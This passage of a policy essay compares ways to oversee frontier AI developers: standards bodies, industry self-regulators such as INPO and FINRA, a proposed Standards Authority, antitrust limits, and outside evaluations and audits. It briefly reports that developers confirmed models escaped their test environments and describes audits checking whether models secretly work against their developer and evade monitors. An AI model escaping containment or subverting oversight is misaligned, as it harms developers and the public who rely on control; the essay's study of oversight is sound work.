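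These findings are consistent with each other if certification helps firms that take it seriously and does little for the rest. Much the same is probably true of AI developers, but the evidence is a poor guide to preventing catastrophes. American factories report their toxic emissions every year, so managers, regulators and researchers can see whether the system works. A developer whose process is failing may see no sign of it until disaster strikes. The factories were also subject to the Clean Air Act, which was enforced through inspections and fines, so the studies can't show what certificates would achieve without such a law.

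### What standards offer against catastrophe

Standards are most promising for the parts of risk management that change little from one model to the next, such as separating a developer's safety reviewers from its sales team, protecting staff who raise concerns, and recording who accepted a risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI also require developers to link each capability threshold to a likelihood and severity of harm, and to define what triggers a deeper analysis or outside testing. A committee could agree on all of these requirements without knowing which capabilities next year's models will have.

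Where the science is unsettled, however, a committee may write a poor test that stays in force for years, and companies that pass it may believe they are safe. The penalty is also very small compared with the harm. A developer that contributes to an epidemic might lose its certificate, which would inconvenience it in dealing with business customers.

The best-known complaint about consensus standards is that they take too long, and the usual reply is that standards bodies have faster options. ISO and IEC can publish a technical specification or a publicly available specification with committee approval, without a worldwide vote. The European Commission has proposed broader reforms, including wider use of specifications written elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reforms would cut the average time for a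 European standard from six years to four.

This reply is partly right. A specification that takes a year is far more useful than a standard that takes six. But EN 18286 became a harmonised standard about a year after its public enquiry began, even with the exceptional measures available, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning about it. Working faster also removes some of what makes a standard valuable. If a small group writes the text and leaves objections for the next edition, the result is closer to an expert opinion than to a consensus standard, and the experts best placed to write it quickly often work for frontier developers.

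Documents that can be published quickly are therefore better suited to test methods than to limits on risk. A specification could describe how many skilled attackers should try to get past a biology filter, how long they should have, and how to count their successes. The committee would not have to agree on an acceptable failure rate. A regulator could set one later, when every developer would already be measuring failures the same way.

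## Industry bodies that write and enforce their own rules

A shared test method achieves little if developers can choose not to use it. A self-regulatory organisation, unlike a standards body, requires its members to follow its rules, inspects their compliance and penalises those who fail.

A trade association exists mainly to promote its members' common interests. It may publish a code of conduct, but it is usually reluctant to enforce one against companies that pay its fees and can leave. Some definitions of self-regulation cover only voluntary arrangements like this. CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, defines AI self-regulation as voluntary and free from the threat of legal enforcement. That would exclude FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, because federal law requires brokers to join it.

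The Frontier Model Forum is much closer to a trade association than to FINRA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical reports on topics like testing models for dangerous capabilities, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This work is useful, but the Forum has published no procedure for inspecting members or punishing those that ignore their own safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without breaking any Forum rule.

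Other industries have tried stronger versions, with very different results.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, America's nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' view that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

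About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some of its members are engineers on loan from other utilities, so they know what a well-run control room looks like. The team watches operators work, interviews staff and compares what it sees with INPO's written standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. Rees thought the embarrassment of a poor grade in front of peers was one of INPO's most effective tools.

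Financial incentives reinforce the nuclear industry's self-regulation through INPO. The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO's inspectors can tell which utilities are careful, which partly makes up for the insurer's inability to tell on its own. Federal law also makes the utilities share the cost of harm to the public. If an accident exhausts a plant's own liability insurance, every other operator has to contribute, and in 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million for each reactor.

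Peer pressure still needed government backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. In Rees's account, the background threat of NRC action gives plant owners a reason to heed INPO's private warnings.

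In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and utilities had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. INPO's inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage developing.

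### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. America's Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and listening to their neighbours.

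In the 1990s companies mostly assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside verification or publish individual companies' progress. It could have expelled a company that neglected the codes, but it would have lost a paying member and drawn attention to the failure.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using factories' official emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, which covered about 3,600 facilities and 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

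Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than others in the same business. This would not count against the programme if it had reformed them, but King and Lenox found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Membership may have made heavy polluters look respectable without making them clean up.

Later work supports the finding on pollution but also found a safety benefit. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion paper on industrial accidents, they found that membership cut the likelihood of an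 accident by more than two-thirds.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, so managers have reason to use good advice on avoiding one. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. An AI catastrophe would be as visible as an explosion, but it would mostly harm outsiders, as pollution does. The encouraging result on accidents may therefore not carry over to AI.

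### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an example of an industry body with legal backing. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It oversees more than 3,000 firms. Brokers generally have to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion usually means closing down.

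The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably could not legally end a company's business on its own authority.

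Even these powers have not made FINRA a strong deterrent. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a complaint from FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about 6% of the company's revenue in the previous year. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". Kahn reports that it labelled no firms in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault.

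*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, provides better evidence, drawn from American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves some credit for making these findings possible, since the data came from its public register, whereas nobody outside the nuclear industry could do a similar study of INPO's grades.

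### What the stronger bodies have in common

| | Can a company stay out? | Who inspects members? | Heaviest penalty | Government agency behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Nobody | None published | None |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | Mostly the members themselves | Expulsion, in theory | None with a formal role |
| INPO | Hardly, because of insurance | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Higher premiums and pressure on the board | NRC |
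| FINRA | No, if it deals with the public | FINRA staff | Expulsion from the business | SEC |

INPO and FINRA can inspect their members, make leaving very expensive and rely on a government agency when a member resists. Responsible Care could do none of these things. Three cases can't show which feature matters most, but Lenox and Jennifer Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade associations' environmental programmes offers some evidence. Programmes without explicit penalties tended to attract the more polluting companies, while a credible threat of expulsion helped to keep them out.

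INPO also benefited from a strong sense of shared fate, which is usually too weak an incentive to rely on. Suppose, for illustration, that ten equal companies share a reputation, and one of them can save $10 million by neglecting a rule, which would cost the industry $50 million in lost trust. The company bears only a tenth of that loss, $5 million, so it comes out ahead. If there were only three companies, its share would be almost $17 million, and it would do better to follow the rule. A small group of frontier developers might therefore police itself more willingly than a large industry would, at least against breaches that become public.

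Two of INPO's advantages would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. In the 1980s most American utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer who taught another plant how to avoid shutdowns was not helping a competitor. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector on loan from Google would learn things at OpenAI that could help Google compete. Nuclear engineers also largely agreed on what good operation looked like, whereas nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable AI model is under control.

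### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the body would test models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

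At first, developers would voluntarily submit models "up to 30 days before release". Kahn reports this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could submit a model a week before release and still comply. Once the tests proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a frontier model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the situation became serious enough.

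Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC, although overseeing biology tests would be far from the SEC's usual work. Congress could choose a different agency for AI, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already supervises an organisation that writes and enforces reliability rules for the electricity grid. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to supervise such organisations, but this is incorrect.

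The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's fuller summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

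The new body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority would test models itself or leave this to CAISI, the government's testing centre. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the rules could cover their models later if those models became capable enough.

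The reports describe no penalties at all. A developer that failed a test might face expulsion, a public notice or nothing.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Some websites have since claimed that it launched in the autumn, but this remains unconfirmed. Signatories to the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, CNA reported. They may therefore have to choose auditors before any industry body has decided what an auditor needs to know.

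### The case for the authority

Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI, the government's AI testing body, in July after about three months. The administration had already removed its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Some members of the companies' working group also doubt that CAISI has enough resources to test frontier models thoroughly. An industry body could pay salaries close to what developers pay, buy the computing power that large tests require and keep working through changes of government.

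An industry body could act faster than a standards committee if it actually updated its tests every quarter, and it would give the public one set of results to compare.

The authority might also make promises easier to keep. In the two-developer game, it could inspect both developers and punish cheating, which otherwise carries no penalty. But it would need at least some of FINRA's powers to do this, and the three companies have not announced that it will have any of them.

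Developers do have some sense of shared fate. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, records that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments. When OpenAI cancelled a release at the end of the month, Donald Trump and the Speaker of the House called the leaders of the AI companies, not only OpenAI's, to the White House. However, Trump had told the United Nations that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". A developer that ignored the authority would have much less to fear from the federal government than a utility that ignored INPO, because the NRC could order the utility to shut its plant.

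### Who pays and who gets left out

The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare the proposal with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. They note that FINRA tries to avoid capture by giving representatives of the public more seats on its board than the industry has. Even this may fail if the public representatives acquire conflicts of interest.

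The comparison with credit ratings is only partly fair. Banks could choose whichever agency gave the best rating, while a single authority would have no competitors. But a developer can leave a voluntary body, which has much the same effect. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without endangering itself, but if three AI companies shared a body's cost equally, expelling one would remove a third of the budget and leave one of the world's most capable developers outside the rules.

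Some of the people the companies have considered for senior positions also have ties to those companies. 李 names two possible scientific advisers: Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR evaluates developers' models. Such ties are hard to avoid because these two are among the best-qualified people for the work.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that funders outside the industry pay for writing the rules on what counts as safe, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Public bodies could supply some of the rules' content. In October the UK's AI Security Institute offered to help develop technical practices that might later become formal standards. The institute does not want to make them compulsory, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The authority could adopt such practices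 and concentrate on enforcing them, which would give its members less influence over how strict the rules are.

A second objection is that the authority could take the place of a law. Legislators who see companies building a regulator may decide they can wait, and the White House has already told the companies to go first. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepts a voluntary start as pragmatic but wants a precise plan for making the rules mandatory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, initially favoured a much stronger option, a federal agency similar to the one for aviation that could block a model from its first day.

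American utilities set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east. Congress authorised mandatory rules only in 2005, after another blackout had cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. This history suggests that formal rules for AI may not follow as "quickly" as Hassabis writes they could once the tests worked. An AI body could move to mandatory rules faster if the companies asked Congress for a firm date now, before they grow used to voluntary ones.

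Aidan Gomez, the head of the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Like the large developers, Gomez has an interest in the outcome. Cohere received the lowest score in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, so it would probably have to change more than most companies under common rules.

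Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people hold their views on safety sincerely, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A Mozilla report in September estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the best closed American ones.

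If that estimate is roughly right, leaving these developers out would also be bad for safety. By the following spring, an open model outside the authority's rules might pose the same dangers the authority had found in a closed one. Hassabis would cover all frontier models, open or closed, wherever their developers are based, but exempt everything below the frontier. He also wants the body to update the threshold regularly as capabilities improve. If it keeps raising the threshold, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as useful to a terrorist. Setting the threshold at a fixed level of dangerous ability would avoid this, but would bring in more small companies each year.

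Another weakness is that the voluntary review Hassabis describes happens shortly before release, too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. INPO inspects plants while they are running. An AI equivalent would put inspectors inside companies during training, where they would see the industry's most valuable secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become a prime target for spies.

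### Antitrust

Competition law may stop an industry body from using its strongest powers. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Three rivals that agree on how to measure a filter's failure rate probably face little legal risk, since a common test can help customers compare products. If they agree to hold back their next models for six months, they are limiting what they sell, which courts treat with great suspicion.

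Developers may not be able to defend the delay by saying it is for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar claim. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that a pause was temporary, tied to a specific danger and no longer than necessary, but no court has ruled on that argument for AI.

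Companies that use safety rules against rivals can also face antitrust liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with their own recruits to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from antitrust liability. If the authority wrote a test that only expensive closed models could pass, a developer of open models could bring a similar case. So could non-members if large cloud companies punished them by refusing to rent them computing power.

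In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate, he warned that this could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies much less to a waiver that covers only shared tests and incident reports and excludes prices, customers and launch dates.

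The loss of federal oversight makes the legal problem worse. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private authority that no agency supervised could not use that defence. A 2004 law gives standards organisations some protection, mainly by limiting damages, but only if their procedures are open and balanced. It does not protect the companies taking part. The three developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, but that would not stop a state or a competitor from suing.

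## Evaluation, audit and certification by outsiders

Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle when a developer brings in an outside checker on its own, because the developer doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each did this in the autumn of 2026. The value of a good result depends on what the outsiders checked.

An evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators typically give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They may look for dangerous abilities or for bad behaviour such as lying. Audits examine the company instead: a compliance audit checks whether it did what it said it would do, and a safety audit checks whether what it does is enough.

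### One company, three results

Suppose the developer of the hacking agent promises in its safety framework to release the agent only if the safeguards fail in fewer than 5% of simulated criminal campaigns. The developer runs the tests, measures a 4% failure rate and releases the agent.

An outside evaluator finds that the agent, without safeguards, can break into a replica of a hospital network. This shows that the agent is dangerous, but not whether the company has handled the danger well.

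A compliance auditor then reads the test records, confirms the 4% and checks that the right executive approved the release. The company passes.

A safety auditor enters the same 4% into the fault tree. Using the earlier invented figures, including 1,000 criminal campaigns a year, the auditor calculates that the agent would cause about 0.41 dangerous hospital shutdowns a year, or one every two and a half years. If society will tolerate at most one every 50 years, the company fails, because the rate is 20 times the limit.

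A developer can also fail a compliance audit by promising more than the tolerance requires. If it promises a failure rate below 0.05% and measures 0.08%, it fails the audit, although the tolerance allows 0.1%. If outsiders check only whether developers keep their own promises, developers have a reason to promise less.

| | Evaluation | Compliance audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | What can this model do? | Did the company do what it said? | Is what it does enough? |
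| **Access the checker needs** | The model, ideally with its safeguards off, and time to test it | Internal records, test logs and staff | All of these, plus details of training and safeguards, and an agreed risk tolerance |
| **Who chooses and pays** | Usually the developer chooses; it, a charity or a government pays | The developer | Nobody does so routinely; the developer chooses the embedded evaluators who come closest |
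| **Who reads the result** | The developer, and the public if the contract allows | The developer, and sometimes officials and the public | The developer, and the public with some redactions |

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 comes from a compliance audit, so it has the same limits.

Evaluation is the most developed of these checks, but its results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a larger system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

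Outsiders can improve on a developer's own tests by bringing specialist knowledge and thinking of new ways to probe a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, thinks they can also help confirm that a developer's tests measure the right abilities. In its account, however, developers themselves decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, whereas in a safety audit someone else would judge that.

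### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he proposed that Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, which it could do without a law. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

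Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. It may still do careful work, but a harsh report could put much more than its evaluation fee at risk.

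In October Anthropic gave similar access to six researchers from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic gave up its right to block what METR publishes. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

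Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and so far only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He predicted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped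 the practice would become standard. Krell is right about the numbers, and the comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives each of them the internal resources it considers necessary for a particular assessment, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right, because an employee can stumble on a problem that nobody thought to include in an assessment's terms.

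Apollo's part of the work shows what a safety audit might look like. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developer:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

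The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because if OpenAI's monitors would miss an attempt, finding none is very weak evidence that none occurred. An outsider who tested only the finished model could hardly check either claim.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are fairly good, though readers may sometimes be told that Apollo is worried but not be given the reason.

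Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

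OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its promise under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has brought in Accenture and METR, but whether it counts either towards the accord is unclear. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named anyone. Because the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", companies may commission very different checks and describe them in the same words.

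### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. The Illinois law, SB 315, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

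The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly checks compliance. A developer must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds and safeguards, and then follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer of the hacking agent could pass with its 5% limit, since the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 5% is low enough. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. This could reveal that executives ignore the safety team, but the auditor still does not judge how much danger remains.

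The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect valuable secrets from theft, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to prove later what it saw.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including in frontier model safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Act, experience of employing or contracting with suitable experts counts towards this, so a large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few.

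The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit provisions also entitle state officials only to a redacted copy. The report has to explain the auditor's methods and any serious departures from the rules, so outsiders should learn much more from it than from an ISO certificate.

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual compliance audits from 2026 and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor checking compliance with that ban would have had to consider how dangerous the model still was. A compliance audit is therefore largely the same as a safety audit if the rule itself requires an acceptable level of risk.

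### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed two narrower laws on 9 September 2026. They regulate the auditors and leave developers free to do without them.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) has a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". By 2028 the agency must publish its criteria, which must take account of applicants' technical skill and conflicts of interest. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they plan to use, and the agency can suspend or remove an organisation that falls short. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, if payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit against a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

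An earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with the law, and advanced standards would have identified systems that were substantially better than the law required. The enacted version dropped the commission and both sets of standards, which left California without an official starting point for safety audits.

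AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. From 2029 these auditors must join a public register. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who had a major role in its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

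According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company they audited for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Someone auditing OpenAI can therefore apply for a job there the day after the audit ends.

The final law requires auditors to give their report to the company they audited, not to the public or the state. Auditors must explain in the report what they could not check. They must follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few exist for frontier models.

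### Levels of assurance

If Apollo spent four months inside OpenAI and an accounting firm spent two weeks reading documents at a rival, both companies could claim to have had an independent audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such claims comparable. The levels rise from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

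The proposal is useful because a reader could see at once how much an auditor had relied on the company's word. But a high level would only mean that the auditor's conclusion was well supported. An auditor could be very confident that a developer had kept to a 5% limit even if that limit was too weak, so companies that advertise a level should also state the question the auditor answered.

### The experiment in Gujarat

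In nearly all these arrangements, the company chooses who checks it and often pays them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a plant had to change its audit firm after three years. Auditors who submitted inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

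The audits were still so unreliable that the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers. In 2009, the regulator asked researchers to help reform the system, according to the University of Chicago Urban Labs.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the trial for two years at all 473 plants in two industrial regions that private firms were eligible to audit. They randomly put half the plants in each region under a new system with four parts:

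- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Toward the end of the trial, the researchers had the same agencies repeat a sample of those auditors' readings too, so they could check how accurate the auditors' readings were in both groups.

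Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, not just from using more honest auditors.

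The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and would now receive accurate reports.

In the trial, Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries.

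### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system should worry legislators in Illinois and California. It had qualified auditors, limits on how long they could serve one client and severe penalties for cheating, yet nearly a third of its audits contained a false pass. The new state laws rely on the same kinds of safeguard. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, since a famous nonprofit has more reputation to lose than a firm selling $200 reports. But that argument applies only to well-known organisations, and a new market will attract others.

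Central payment would be the easiest part to copy because it wouldn't require any new science. Each large developer could pay into a fund managed by Illinois, which could then pay auditors a fixed rate. The state would have to change its law, which requires developers to hire auditors themselves.

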